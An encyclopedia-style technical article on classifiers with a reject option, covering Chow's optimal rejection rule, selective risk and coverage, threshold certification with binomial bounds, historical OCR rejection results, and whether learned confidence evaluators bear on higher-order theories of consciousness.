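# The reject option, selective classification and learned confidence in machine learning

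## Machines that decline to answer, and the question about consciousness

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scans into healthy and diseased or handwritten marks into the ten digits. Most classifiers return a class for every input, however poor the input is. A classifier with a reject option may give no answer, and the case then usually goes to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for such classifiers in 1957. The idea has since spread to medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can do more harm than a late one, and to language models that say they do not know.

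Some of these machines abstain by a fixed rule that compares a number the classifier already produces with a cut-off. Others contain an evaluator, a component trained to judge whether another component's state or answer is right. For most buyers, this difference matters only if it changes the error rate, but it also matters in the philosophy of mind. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, and an evaluator, unlike a cut-off, seems at least at first sight to represent the rest of the system.

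### A digit reader and a smudged 4

For example, a machine might read the postcodes on envelopes one digit at a time. On one wet envelope, the ink of a 4 has run and nearly closed its open top, so it could pass for a 9. The predictor, the part of the machine that produces the answer, returns ten numbers that add up to one, such as 0.55 for 4, 0.43 for 9, and 0.02 shared among the other eight digits. Each number is an estimate of a posterior probability, the probability of a class given this input. The true posterior probability of a 4 is the fraction of all marks looking just like this one that their writers meant as a 4, and the predictor's estimate of it can be wrong. The predictor's answer is the digit with the largest number, here 4.

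The rejector determines whether that answer goes out. It uses a confidence score, which is any number that ranks answers from least to most likely to be correct. A widely used score for neural networks is the softmax response, which is the highest class probability. For the wet 4, it is 0.55. If the engineers set the threshold at 0.9, the machine withholds the 4 and sends the envelope to a clerk, while a clean 7 with a score of 0.99 goes through. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write this system as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*). The predictor *f* gives the class, and the selection function *g* equals 1 when the confidence score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

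Suppose the machine reads 1,000 digits, and that the predictor, left to itself, would get 950 of them right. With the threshold at 0.9 the result might be this:

| | Answer given | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 891 | 59 |
| Predictor wrong | 9 | 41 |

Coverage is the fraction of cases that the system answers, here 900 in 1,000, or 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 9 in 900, or 1%, compared with 5% without a rejector. The clerk also has to read 59 digits that the system would have read correctly. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call these 59 cases false rejects and the 9 errors false accepts. One measure in their survey is the fraction of all cases in which the system either answers correctly or withholds a wrong answer. The digit reader scores 93.2% on this measure, below the 95% it would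 score by never abstaining, because the measure treats an unnecessary referral to the clerk as equally bad as a misdirected letter. A reject option is worthwhile only if errors are worse than abstentions, and Chow's rule sets the threshold according to how much worse they are.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises. The scores affect its shape only through their ranking. If an engineer squared every score and the threshold, the machine would still withhold the same digits.

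### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

The wet 4 is hard to classify because the classes overlap. Some marks meant as 4s and some meant as 9s have exactly this shape, so more training data will not separate them. Abstaining on such cases is called ambiguity rejection.

Suppose a machine trained only on digits has to read a G in a Canadian postcode. Its ten probabilities must still add up to one, and none of them stands for "not a digit". The predictor may well return 0.97 for 6, in which case the softmax response clears the threshold and the machine prints a 6. Novelty rejection means abstaining on inputs unlike the training data. It generally needs a measure other than the top probability, such as an estimate of how common similar images were in training.

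Hendrickx and colleagues describe a program for classifying stages of sleep that its developers had trained only on adults. It was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. After the developers added a detector for unusual inputs, the program declined to answer for most of the children.

Hendrickx and colleagues derive the two types of rejection from a standard decomposition of expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the spread of true answers for the same input. Bias is the predictor's systematic error. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the predictor were trained on a different sample. High noise or high bias calls for ambiguity rejection, and high variance calls for novelty rejection. If the digit reader is retrained on another batch of envelopes, its scores for the wet 4 will still be nearly even, but its answer for the G may change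 from a 6 to a 0. The boundary between the two types is not quite settled. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity rejection to inherent randomness alone, and treat a badly chosen type of model as a reason to switch models.

### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort the designs by what passes between predictor and rejector, and arrive at three architectures.

A separated rejector receives each image first and passes only the accepted ones to the predictor. It typically measures how unusual the image is. It works with any predictor and saves some computation, but it receives nothing back from the predictor, so it has no information about which digits the predictor confuses. It would probably reject the G and accept the wet 4.

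A dependent rejector runs after the predictor and works from the predictor's output or its internal representation of the image. The simplest method is to threshold the softmax response. An engineer could also alter the image slightly many times and count how often the answer stays 4, or train several predictors and measure how much they agree. Engineers can add a dependent rejector to a finished predictor without retraining it, but that predictor will have learned its task without taking the option to abstain into account.

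An integrated rejector is part of a single model that learns to predict and to reject at the same time. The digit reader would have an eleventh output, "reject", and its training would penalise wrong answers much more heavily than rejections. According to the survey, the predictor and the rejector cannot be distinguished in such a model.

We cannot tell from this sorting which machines contain an evaluator. The dependent architecture covers both a simple cut-off at 0.9 and a second neural network trained on the predictor's mistakes. The survey also classifies as "integrated" some networks with a separate output for rejection, which an engineer could easily identify.

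### The higher-order claim

Higher-order theories start from the observation that much perception is unconscious. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, give the example of a driver who "comes to" after miles of daydreaming and remembers nothing of the road. The driver must have seen the road, or the car would have crashed. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex are not aware of seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet can grasp objects there with about 80% of normal accuracy. On the higher-order view, these perceptions are unconscious because the person is not aware of having them. Rosenthal (2026), in another encyclopedia entry titled *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, states the theories' common starting point, the transitivity principle, which holds that no mental state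 is conscious if the person who has it is wholly unaware of having it.

Higher-order theories explain this awareness by a further representation. A first-order state represents something in the world, such as a red light ahead. A higher-order state represents one of the system's own states, such as its seeing a red light. Most versions treat the two states as distinct, and most hold that the higher-order state is itself usually unconscious, since otherwise it would need a third state to make it conscious, and so on without end. The versions disagree about whether the higher-order state is more like a perception or a thought, and about what other conditions it must meet. First-order theories hold that a perception can be conscious without a higher-order state, simply because it is available to guide thought and action.

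In the digit reader, the activity that stands for "4" is a first-order state, at least in the thin sense of representation that engineers use. When the machine withholds its answer, something in it may represent that activity as unreliable, or a confidence score may merely have fallen below a threshold. In both cases the envelope goes to a clerk.

Experiments on human confidence face the same difficulty. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) simulated a subject who judges whether a stimulus moves left or right and then rates confidence in that judgment. In the first-order model, one internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. The second-order model uses a separate confidence signal, together with the choice just made, to infer the state of the part that decided. Both models reproduce the common experimental finding that a stronger stimulus raises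 confidence in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones. The first-order model does so because a strong stimulus leads to an error only when noise has pushed the signal just past the boundary between left and right, where confidence is low.

Behaviour carries some information. Unlike the second-order model, the first-order model cannot detect an error it has just made, because its confidence in a two-way choice can never drop below 0.5. The softmax response has a similar limit. The machine always answers with the most probable digit, so the score can never favour a different one. But a reject option only requires a machine to abstain on hard cases, which it can do without detecting any error of its own.

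Outward behaviour is an even poorer guide to consciousness in language models. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that developers train these systems to imitate what people say, including their reports of experience, so role-play can explain such reports. Researchers have therefore turned to mechanisms. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* proposes deriving indicators from neuroscientific theories and using them to inform judgments about particular systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model in which evidence about fine-grained organisation carries more weight than surface evidence. Inspecting computations usually assumes computational functionalism, the disputed view that the right computations are enough for consciousness on any hardware.

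Researchers also disagree about whether an evaluator is the right thing to look for. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) takes higher-order theory to imply a dedicated component that re-represents the system's internal state, and predicts that removing it should disrupt confidence judgments but leave performance intact. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) is more doubtful, noting that animals also opt out of trials when the evidence is weak, and that researchers have traced the confidence signals to parietal and orbitofrontal circuits, outside the prefrontal mechanisms that higher-order theories usually invoke. It adds that artificial networks compute confidence "without any plausible higher-order phenomenology". Rosenthal, a leading defender of higher-order theory, also distinguishes higher-order awareness from metacognition, the capacity to monitor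 and assess what one knows. People can be aware of a state without assessing it, and they can also monitor their thinking unconsciously, as when the solution to a problem suddenly occurs to someone who had stopped thinking about it.

### Three questions for any design

The dispute is about what happens inside the machine, and the answers to three questions give the relevant facts about any rejector.

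The rejector's input may be the image, the predictor's output or the predictor's internal activations. A higher-order state has to be about the system's own states, so it matters whether the rejector receives any information about them.

Rejectors differ in their training. Some were not trained separately from the predictor, while others learned to recognise unusual images or to predict whether the predictor's answer is correct.

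The system may use its confidence estimate only to decide whether to give the predictor's answer. It may also pass the estimate to other processes, which then treat the answer differently depending on how reliable it is estimated to be.

Suppose two digit readers use the same predictor. Machine A withholds an answer when the softmax response is below 0.9. For Machine B, engineers ran the predictor on old envelopes whose digits they knew, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict that mark from the predictor's internal activations. The network's output controls the gate and also goes to the part of the machine that checks the whole postcode against a list of real ones, which gives less weight to digits the network rates as less likely to be right. Suppose also that, with a suitable threshold, Machine B withholds exactly the same 100 of the 1,000 digits as Machine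 A. The two machines then have the same four numbers in the table and the same coverage and selective risk.

The two machines still differ on all three questions. Machine A's rejector reads one number at the predictor's output, while Machine B's reads activity inside the predictor. Machine B's rejector learned to predict the predictor's mistakes, but nobody trained Machine A's to predict anything, since the number it reads comes from training to name digits. In Machine A, only the gate uses the result. An engineer could delete Machine B's small network without affecting how well the predictor names digits. The only comparable part to delete in Machine A is the comparison with 0.9, because its confidence score is the same probability used to choose the answer.

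The predictor's activations carry plenty of information about blots, so even after its training, Machine B's small network may have learned only that blotted ink tends to go with errors. It would then be tracking a property of the envelope. Fleming and Daw similarly distinguish actively inferring the decider's state from being passively sensitive to how hard the decision is. To tell which Machine B does, an engineer would need equally blotted images, some of which the predictor reads correctly and some incorrectly, and would have to check whether the small network's output still separates the correct readings from the errors.

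## Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

Chow worked for the Burroughs Corporation, and the machine in the 1957 paper was meant to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, and some signals fit two characters almost equally well. A simple safeguard is to reject a signal when its second-best match is too close to its best. Chow noted that this design is not necessarily the best one and set out to find the best. The method was to assign a loss to every outcome and have the machine make the decision with the lowest expected loss, with "reject" as one of the possible decisions.

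### The machine of 1957

A permanent magnet magnetises the ink, and the character then passes a read head, which turns its shape into a voltage that varies over time. This signal runs along a delay line with a row of taps, so that at one instant the taps hold samples of the whole signal as a list of voltages, *v*. With perfect print and noiseless electronics, character *i* would always produce the same list, *aᵢ*.

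The designer must supply several quantities in advance. The prior probability *pᵢ* is how often character *i* occurs. The density *F*(*v*|*aᵢ*) is how likely the signal *v* is when the character is *i*, given the usual wear and noise. The weights give the loss from each decision: *wᵢᵢ* for reading character *i* correctly, *wᵢ₀* for rejecting it, and *wᵢⱼ* for misreading it as *j*. Chow required the loss to be greater for a misreading than for a rejection, and greater for a rejection than for a correct reading. The loss can also differ between misreadings, since taking a 4 for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a 9.

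With *c* characters there are *c* + 1 possible decisions, one for each character and one for "reject". The first stage of the machine computes *F*(*v*|*aᵢ*) for every character. The second stage has a channel for each decision, which adds up the losses that decision would risk:

- character channel *j*: *Xⱼ*(*v*) = Σᵢ *wᵢⱼ pᵢ F*(*v*|*aᵢ*)
- rejection channel: *X₀*(*v*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ₀ pᵢ F*(*v*|*aᵢ*)

A comparison network then finds the channel with the smallest output. If that is the rejection channel, the machine rejects the input. Otherwise, it identifies the input as that channel's character.

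The rejection channel computes an expected loss, as the character channels do. It does not assess their outputs, although its separate box on the circuit diagram may suggest that it does. Suppose rejection incurs the same loss, *w*ᵣ, for every character. The rejection channel's output is then *w*ᵣ times Σᵢ *pᵢ F*(*v*|*aᵢ*), the overall density of the signal. Dividing every channel by this density does not change which output is smallest, and by Bayes' rule it turns each *pᵢ F*(*v*|*aᵢ*) into the posterior probability of character *i*. Each character channel then carries the expected loss from reading that character, and the rejection channel carries the constant *w*ᵣ, which a fixed voltage could supply. If the rejection loss differs between characters, the rejection channel carries an average of those losses, weighted by the same posteriors that the character channels use, so its output varies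 with the signal.

Before the division, the rejection channel's output tracks how common the signal is. A stray letter G resembles none of the numerals, so *F* is tiny for all of them and the output falls almost to zero. But the character channels' outputs shrink in the same proportion, and the comparison network only identifies which output is smallest. Chow's machine therefore performs ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection, although it computes a quantity that could be used for novelty rejection.

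### The threshold

The usual form of the rule simplifies the losses to 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a misreading and *t* for a rejection. The expected loss of choosing character *k* is then 1 minus the posterior probability of *k*, which is smallest for the most probable character. The expected loss of rejecting is *t*, so the machine should reject when the highest posterior probability is below 1 − *t*.

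For the postcode reader, a threshold of 0.9 is right if sending a digit to the clerk is a tenth as bad as misreading it. If a misreading has a loss of 1, a rejection then has a loss of 0.1. Reading the wet 4, with a posterior of 0.55, has an expected loss of 0.45, so the machine should reject it. Over the 1,000 digits in the earlier table, 9 errors and 100 rejections give a total loss of 9 + 10 = 19, compared with 50 for a machine that always answers. If a rejection had a loss above 0.9, the machine should never reject, because the highest of ten probabilities is at least 0.1 and the expected loss from answering is therefore at most 0.9.

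Chow also proved that no other rule with the same reject rate makes fewer errors. A rule that rejects different signals at the same rate must accept some that Chow's rule rejects and reject an equal share that Chow's rule accepts. The signals it accepts instead have a highest posterior below the threshold, and the ones it rejects instead have a highest posterior above it, so it reads fewer signals correctly.

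If all misreadings are equally bad, the argument depends only on the highest posterior, and how the remaining probability is divided does not matter. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) makes the same point against scores based on entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Suppose the reader gives one smudge 0.55 for 4 and 0.45 for 9, and another 0.60 for 4 and 0.05 for each of eight other digits. The second list has about twice the entropy, so an entropy score would reject the second smudge first, even though its answer is more likely to be right.

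### Two overlapping classes

Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement *x* to sort cases into two equally common classes. In each class *x* follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, and the mean is −1 in the first class and +1 in the second. The posterior probability of the second class is then 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). Without a reject option, the best policy is to choose the second class when *x* is positive and the first when it is negative, which misclassifies 15.9% of cases.

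If the rejection cost *t* is 0.2, the machine should reject when the higher posterior is below 0.8. At that threshold the odds are 4 to 1, so e^(2|*x*|) = 4 and |*x*| = ½ ln 4, or about 0.693.

| | Always answer | Reject when \|*x*\| < 0.693 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0% | 33.4% |
| Answered wrongly, as a share of all cases | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Expected cost per case | 0.159 | 0.112 |

Selective risk is 4.5/66.6, or 6.8%. The classifier would have labelled about two thirds of the rejected cases correctly. This is consistent with the rule, which rejects any case with more than a 20% chance of error, even though the classifier is still more likely to be right than wrong on most such cases.

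One can bound the reject rate without working out the curves. Every rejected case has a risk of at least *t*, so answering them all would contribute at least *t* times the reject rate to the error rate. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) uses this to show that the reject rate cannot exceed the error rate without rejection divided by *t*. Here the limit is 0.159/0.2, or 79%, which is far from tight.

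### Estimating errors without labels

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, found that under the optimum rule the error rate follows from the reject rate. Call 1 minus the highest posterior the risk of a case. Let *R*(*t*) be the fraction of cases with a risk above *t*, which the machine rejects, and let *E*(*t*) be the fraction of all cases that it answers wrongly. Then

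*E*(*t*) = −∫₀ᵗ *s* d*R*(*s*)

To see why, start with the threshold at zero, where the machine answers only cases that carry no risk, and raise it in small steps. The step at *s* adds the cases whose risk is about *s*. This lowers the reject rate *R* by −d*R*(*s*), which is the share of all cases added, and the machine gets a fraction *s* of them wrong. The integral adds up these errors. The curve of the error rate *E* against *R* therefore has slope −*t*. At *t* = 0.2, rejecting another ten cases in a thousand prevents two errors.

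The right-hand side doesn't require the correct answers, so an engineer can run the machine on unlabelled characters and add up the risks of those it accepts. The wet 4 adds 0.45 of an error if the machine accepts it, and a clean 7 adds 0.01. If the machine rejects nothing, the average risk is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on these inputs. The average is also a steadier estimate than a count of mistakes on the same number of labelled characters, because each labelled character contributes only a 0 or a 1.

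Researchers still use the idea. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error for two-class problems from soft labels, which give the probability of a class rather than just naming one. The method averages the uncertainty in the labels and needs no classifier. The estimate is unbiased if the soft labels are the true posteriors. In practice, a soft label may be the average of a few annotators' votes or a language model's stated confidence. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that using poor soft labels can give an unreasonably high estimate.

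### When the posteriors are wrong

Chow's proofs assume that the machine has the true posteriors, and more general versions of the rule need them too. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) covers predictors scored by cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability given to the correct class. The optimal rejector in this setting measures how far the estimated probabilities diverge from the true ones, which are not available in practice.

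In the two-class example, suppose the engineer believes that the variance is 0.5 when it is really 1. The machine gives the same answers as before, because the boundary is still at zero, but its posteriors are too extreme. It now rejects only when |*x*| is below 0.347, which happens in 17% of cases instead of the correct 33%, and errors come to 8.9% of all cases. With no rejection, the error rate estimated from the machine's average risk is 8.3%, about half the real rate of 15.9%.

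Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, found the same bias in a more ordinary situation. They used the right kind of model, normal distributions, but estimated its parameters from samples. Error rates calculated from the observed reject rate were lower than the actual ones. Performance depended on the number of design samples per measurement, and their analysis suggested a ratio of ten or more for the simplest case. They also used the relation to check the model, which is wrong if the risks of unlabelled cases are not distributed as it predicts.

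An engineer who notices that the variance is wrong can repair the rejector by moving the threshold, because the estimated posteriors still put the cases in the right order. Some other mistakes can't be repaired this way. Suppose the variance is correct but the engineer believes that 70% of cases belong to the second class, when only half do. The machine then overstates the probability of the second class everywhere. With a threshold of 0.8, it rejects when *x* lies between −1.12 and 0.27. It rejects 33% of cases, almost exactly the optimal share, but these are not the most uncertain 33%, so errors rise from 4.5% to 6.0%. No single threshold restores the optimal rejection region, which runs from −0.693 to 0.693.

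Two thresholds do restore it. If the machine accepts an answer of "second class" only above 0.903 and an answer of "first class" above 0.632, it rejects exactly the cases it should. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) proposed this remedy of a separate threshold for each class, higher where the machine overstates the posterior and lower where it understates it. The paper reports a proof, given in full in an earlier technical report, that for any reject rate some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. As stated, the result is weak, because setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. The proof leaves open how often separate thresholds do strictly better, and by how much.

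Fumera and colleagues tested this on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where a classifier assigned each pixel to one of five types of land, such as sugar beet or bare soil. Their algorithm starts with no rejections and repeatedly raises whichever threshold increases accuracy most per extra rejection. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every reject rate up to 20%, and a small neural network gave similar results. But they set the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they used for the comparison. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set better than one can, so some of the advantage may not hold on new images.

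Separate thresholds cannot correct the order of cases within a class. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal that rejects every wrong answer before any right one. The postcode reader is right on 95% of digits, so the ideal would make no errors at 90% coverage. The reader's error rate at that coverage is 1%, which is its gap from the ideal. Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to several sources, including real ambiguity in the data, a predictor too simple for the task, and confidence scores in the wrong order. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies, a common repair, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes their order. In their experiments, only scoring methods that used richer features of the input improved the order meaningfully. Rescaling still matters for setting the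 threshold at 1 − *t* directly from the costs. An engineer with enough labelled cases can instead adjust the threshold until the error rate is acceptable, and some methods for doing this come with a guarantee.

### Rejection in early digit readers

Engineers also used rejection without trustworthy posteriors. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) describe a neural network at AT&T Bell Laboratories, trained on digits from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York, with some printed digits added. It had ten output units, one per digit, with a target of +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. They accepted an answer only if the most active unit was above one threshold, the second most active was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. With true posteriors and all errors equally serious,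 the first condition would be enough. These outputs were not posteriors, so the second most active unit could provide extra information.

The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. To bring errors down to 1%, Le Cun and colleagues had to reject 5.7% of the whole test set, or 9% of the handwritten digits alone. They note that they too chose their thresholds on the test set. About half of the errors occurred because segmentation, the earlier step that cuts a postcode into separate digits, had given the network a badly cut image.

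In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology invited developers to a common test of optical character recognition. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports results from 26 organisations in North America and Europe. Most entrants supplied a confidence for each answer, so the organisers could reject the least confident answers first and measure how the error rate fell. About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the digits when no answers were rejected.

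Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, fitted a curve to each system's results on the digits. Nearly all the curves had the same shape, even though the systems used very different methods. The chance that the next rejected answer was an error fell in proportion to the errors that remained, a process Geist and Wilkinson call "inherently inefficient". For all but three systems, the fitted error rate initially fell 53% to 74% as fast as it would with perfect rejection under this pattern.

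The system with the fewest errors, from OCR Systems, Inc., was one of the exceptions. It misread only 1.6% of digits, but its confidences were nearly useless for identifying those errors. According to the fitted curves, rejecting 10% of the digits lowered its error rate only to about 1.5%, while the same rejection rate lowered the error rate of a system from the German firm AEG from 3.5% to about 0.7%. A buyer who could afford to have a clerk read one digit in ten should have preferred AEG's system.

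Some inefficiency in rejection is unavoidable. Geist and Wilkinson define an ideal reader as one that classifies every unambiguous digit correctly with full confidence. For an ambiguous digit, it gives the most probable answer, with confidence equal to the true probability that the answer is correct. Chow's rule is optimal under these conditions, but such a reader would still reject some correct answers. An entrant can also easily fake perfect rejection. One deliberately submitted illegal characters as its answers for most of the images it later rejected, so those rejections were certain to remove errors.

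To see how much the machines could improve, Geist classified the first 10,000 digits by eye and typed a question mark for any that seemed ambiguous. Geist rejected 1.22% of the digits this way and misclassified 0.35% of the rest. At the same reject rate, the best machine made more than four times as many errors. This was one person on part of the test, but such a large gap suggests that the machines' error rates were well above the minimum the handwriting allowed.

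### What Chow's rejector reads and learns

Chow's rejector uses only the posteriors that the predictor outputs, not information about how the predictor computed them. In the 1957 diagram, "reject" is an extra output competing with the characters, as in what Hendrickx and colleagues call an integrated rejector. The same rule written as a cut-off at 1 − *t* is a dependent rejector. Both versions reject exactly the same signals.

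The number that the rule compares with *t* is the probability that the character on the cheque is not a 4, which is also the probability that the answer "4" is wrong. The first description, which concerns only the character on the cheque, is enough to explain everything the rejector does. The comparison network receives the expected loss of every candidate answer before the machine has chosen one, so there is no answer yet to judge, even though the second description sounds like a judgement on the machine's own state.

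In Chow's original rule, the designer sets the costs, supplies the noise statistics and calculates the threshold from them, so the rejector needs no training. Class-specific thresholds involve a little learning, because engineers choose one number per class from labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Both versions use the result only to decide whether to output the answer.

The rejector has no source of information besides the predictor, so it inherits the predictor's mistakes. In the example with the wrong variance, the same faulty densities produced both the answers and the risks, and the machine's estimate of its error rate stayed at 8.3% no matter how many cases it got wrong. Correcting this requires comparing the answers with the outcomes, which only an engineer outside the machine can do in Chow's design.

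## Setting the threshold to guarantee an error rate

To use Chow's rule, an engineer has to state how bad a rejection is compared with a misreading, and often nobody knows. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how bad a needless handover is. A target is often easier to state. A postal service may require that at most 1% of the digits it accepts are wrong, or its clerk may have time to read only 100 rejected digits in every 1,000. Selective classification starts from such a target and looks for the best rejector that meets it.

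### Measuring the trade-off

As before, *f* is the predictor and *g* the selection function. With a loss ℓ of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E for the average over all inputs:

- coverage: φ = E[*g*(*x*)]
- selective risk: *R* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) *g*(*x*)] / φ

Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, AURC = ∫₀¹ *R*(φ) dφ. For *n* labelled cases ranked from most to least confident, the area is the average of the *n* selective risks from accepting the top case, the top two, and so on. Suppose a machine reads five digits and, in that order, gets them right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the area is 0.197.

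An accurate predictor makes few errors, so its area is small even if its confidence score ranks answers badly. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. If both errors were ranked last, the area for the five digits would be 0.13, so the excess is 0.067. Both the area and the excess average over every level of coverage, including many that no customer would choose. If the clerk can take only a tenth of the digits, the postal service mainly needs to know the selective risk at 90% coverage.

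### When costs and targets lead to the same rule

An engineer can minimise the expected cost, as Chow did, or maximise coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, or minimise selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that if the probability distribution is known, Chow's rule solves all three problems, and only the threshold differs between them.

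In the earlier example with two bell curves, maximizing coverage at a selective risk of 6.8% produces the same machine as setting the rejection cost at 0.2. The 6.8% is an average over all accepted cases. The machine accepts cases with up to a 20% chance of error, and the easier ones bring the average down.

When cases tie at the threshold, maximizing coverage within the target error rate can require accepting a random subset of them. Suppose half of all cases carry no risk, the other half carry a risk of 20%, and the target is 5%. Accepting only the safe half gives less coverage than the target allows, and accepting everything gives an error rate of 10%. The best policy accepts the safe half and a random third of the rest. Under Chow's costs, ties never require randomness, because answering and rejecting a borderline case have the same expected cost.

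The result also holds for a mediocre predictor, as long as the rejector ranks cases by that predictor's true chance of error. But in practice nobody knows the distribution, so engineers have to work from a finite number of examples.

### Zero errors by unanimity

The strictest target is zero errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out when a learner can meet it. They assume that the right label is a fixed function of the input, with no noise, and that this function belongs to a known set of candidate classifiers. Training eliminates every candidate that gets a training example wrong. The system then answers a new case only if all the remaining candidates agree. The true classifier is one of them, so a unanimous answer must be right.

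A machine might learn an unknown weight limit from parcels marked "light" or "heavy". If the heaviest light parcel weighed 2.1 kg and the lightest heavy one 2.3 kg, every limit between those weights fits the examples, so the machine abstains inside the gap and answers everywhere else. No rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more often, because for any parcel inside the gap, two possible limits would give different labels, and either limit could be the true one.

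The price is coverage. If there are |*F*| candidates and *m* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

φ ≥ 1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the system answers at least 92.7% of cases. With infinitely many candidates, the coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct an example in which the inputs lie on two facing arcs and the candidates are all the straight lines that could separate the arcs. However many examples there are, the candidates agree only inside polygons whose corners lie on the arcs. Each polygon touches its arc only at those corners, so a new point almost never falls where the candidates agree. A useful guarantee is still possible for easier distributions, such as finite mixtures of Gaussians.

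The system can decide whether to abstain without listing the candidate classifiers. For linear classifiers, it adds the new case to the training set first with one label and then with the other. If a line can separate the classes both times, the training examples do not determine the label, so the system abstains.

In a noise-free problem the true posteriors are all 0 or 1, so Chow's rule would never reject anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener's system can still abstain, because the examples may not settle which classifier is right. It abstains when the remaining candidates disagree about an input, regardless of the confidence of the one that answers. The test with two labels does not use the predictor, so any remaining candidate can serve as one. The system's weakness is its assumption that there is no noise. One mislabelled example can eliminate the true classifier, and after that a unanimous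 answer may be wrong.

### Certifying one threshold

Real labels are noisy, and a deep network has too many possible settings for a unanimity test. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore accepted a small error rate instead of requiring zero, and measured it on held-out data (labelled cases not used in training).

Suppose an engineer fixes a threshold in advance, and the digit reader then makes 12 errors in 1,000 accepted held-out answers. The observed rate is 1.2%, but the sample may have been lucky. The engineer can look for the error rate *b* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

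Σⱼ₌₀¹² C(1000, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05

The solution, about 1.9%, is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the error rate, with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the procedure. If many engineers followed it, each with a fresh sample, at most one in twenty would report a bound below the true error rate.

If an engineer tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one, it may have passed its test by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% failure rate by the number of thresholds, so that each test may fail only 0.05% of the time. With this correction, the same 12 errors support only a guarantee that the error rate is at most about 2.8%.

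Skipping the bound is much worse. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) simulated choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was within the target. With 200 held-out cases and a 5% target, the true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

### The search used for deep networks

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm takes a trained network, a confidence score, a target error rate and a permitted failure rate δ. It runs as follows:

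1. Sort the *m* held-out cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the case in the middle of the list, and count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Compute the exact binomial bound, with δ divided by log₂ *m* (rounded up), the number of tests to come.
4. If the bound is below the target, move to a looser threshold, halfway along the remaining range. Otherwise move to a stricter one.
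5. Repeat until the range is used up, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Halving the range of thresholds at each step requires few tests, so the correction for multiple testing stays small. With 1,100 held-out cases there are 11 tests, and 12 errors in 1,000 accepted answers would give a guaranteed error rate of at most about 2.4%. The guarantee applies to the bound the algorithm returns, which can be above the target if the confidence score ranks answers very badly. The published proof also treats each tested threshold as fixed, although the search uses the labels from earlier tests to choose the next one.

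The best-known result comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network ResNet-50 made five guesses per photograph, and an answer counted as right if any of them was the true category. With a target error rate of 2% and δ of 0.1%, the system answered 59% of the test photographs and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the first guess counted, it answered 26% at the same target. These results date from 2017, and newer networks are more accurate.

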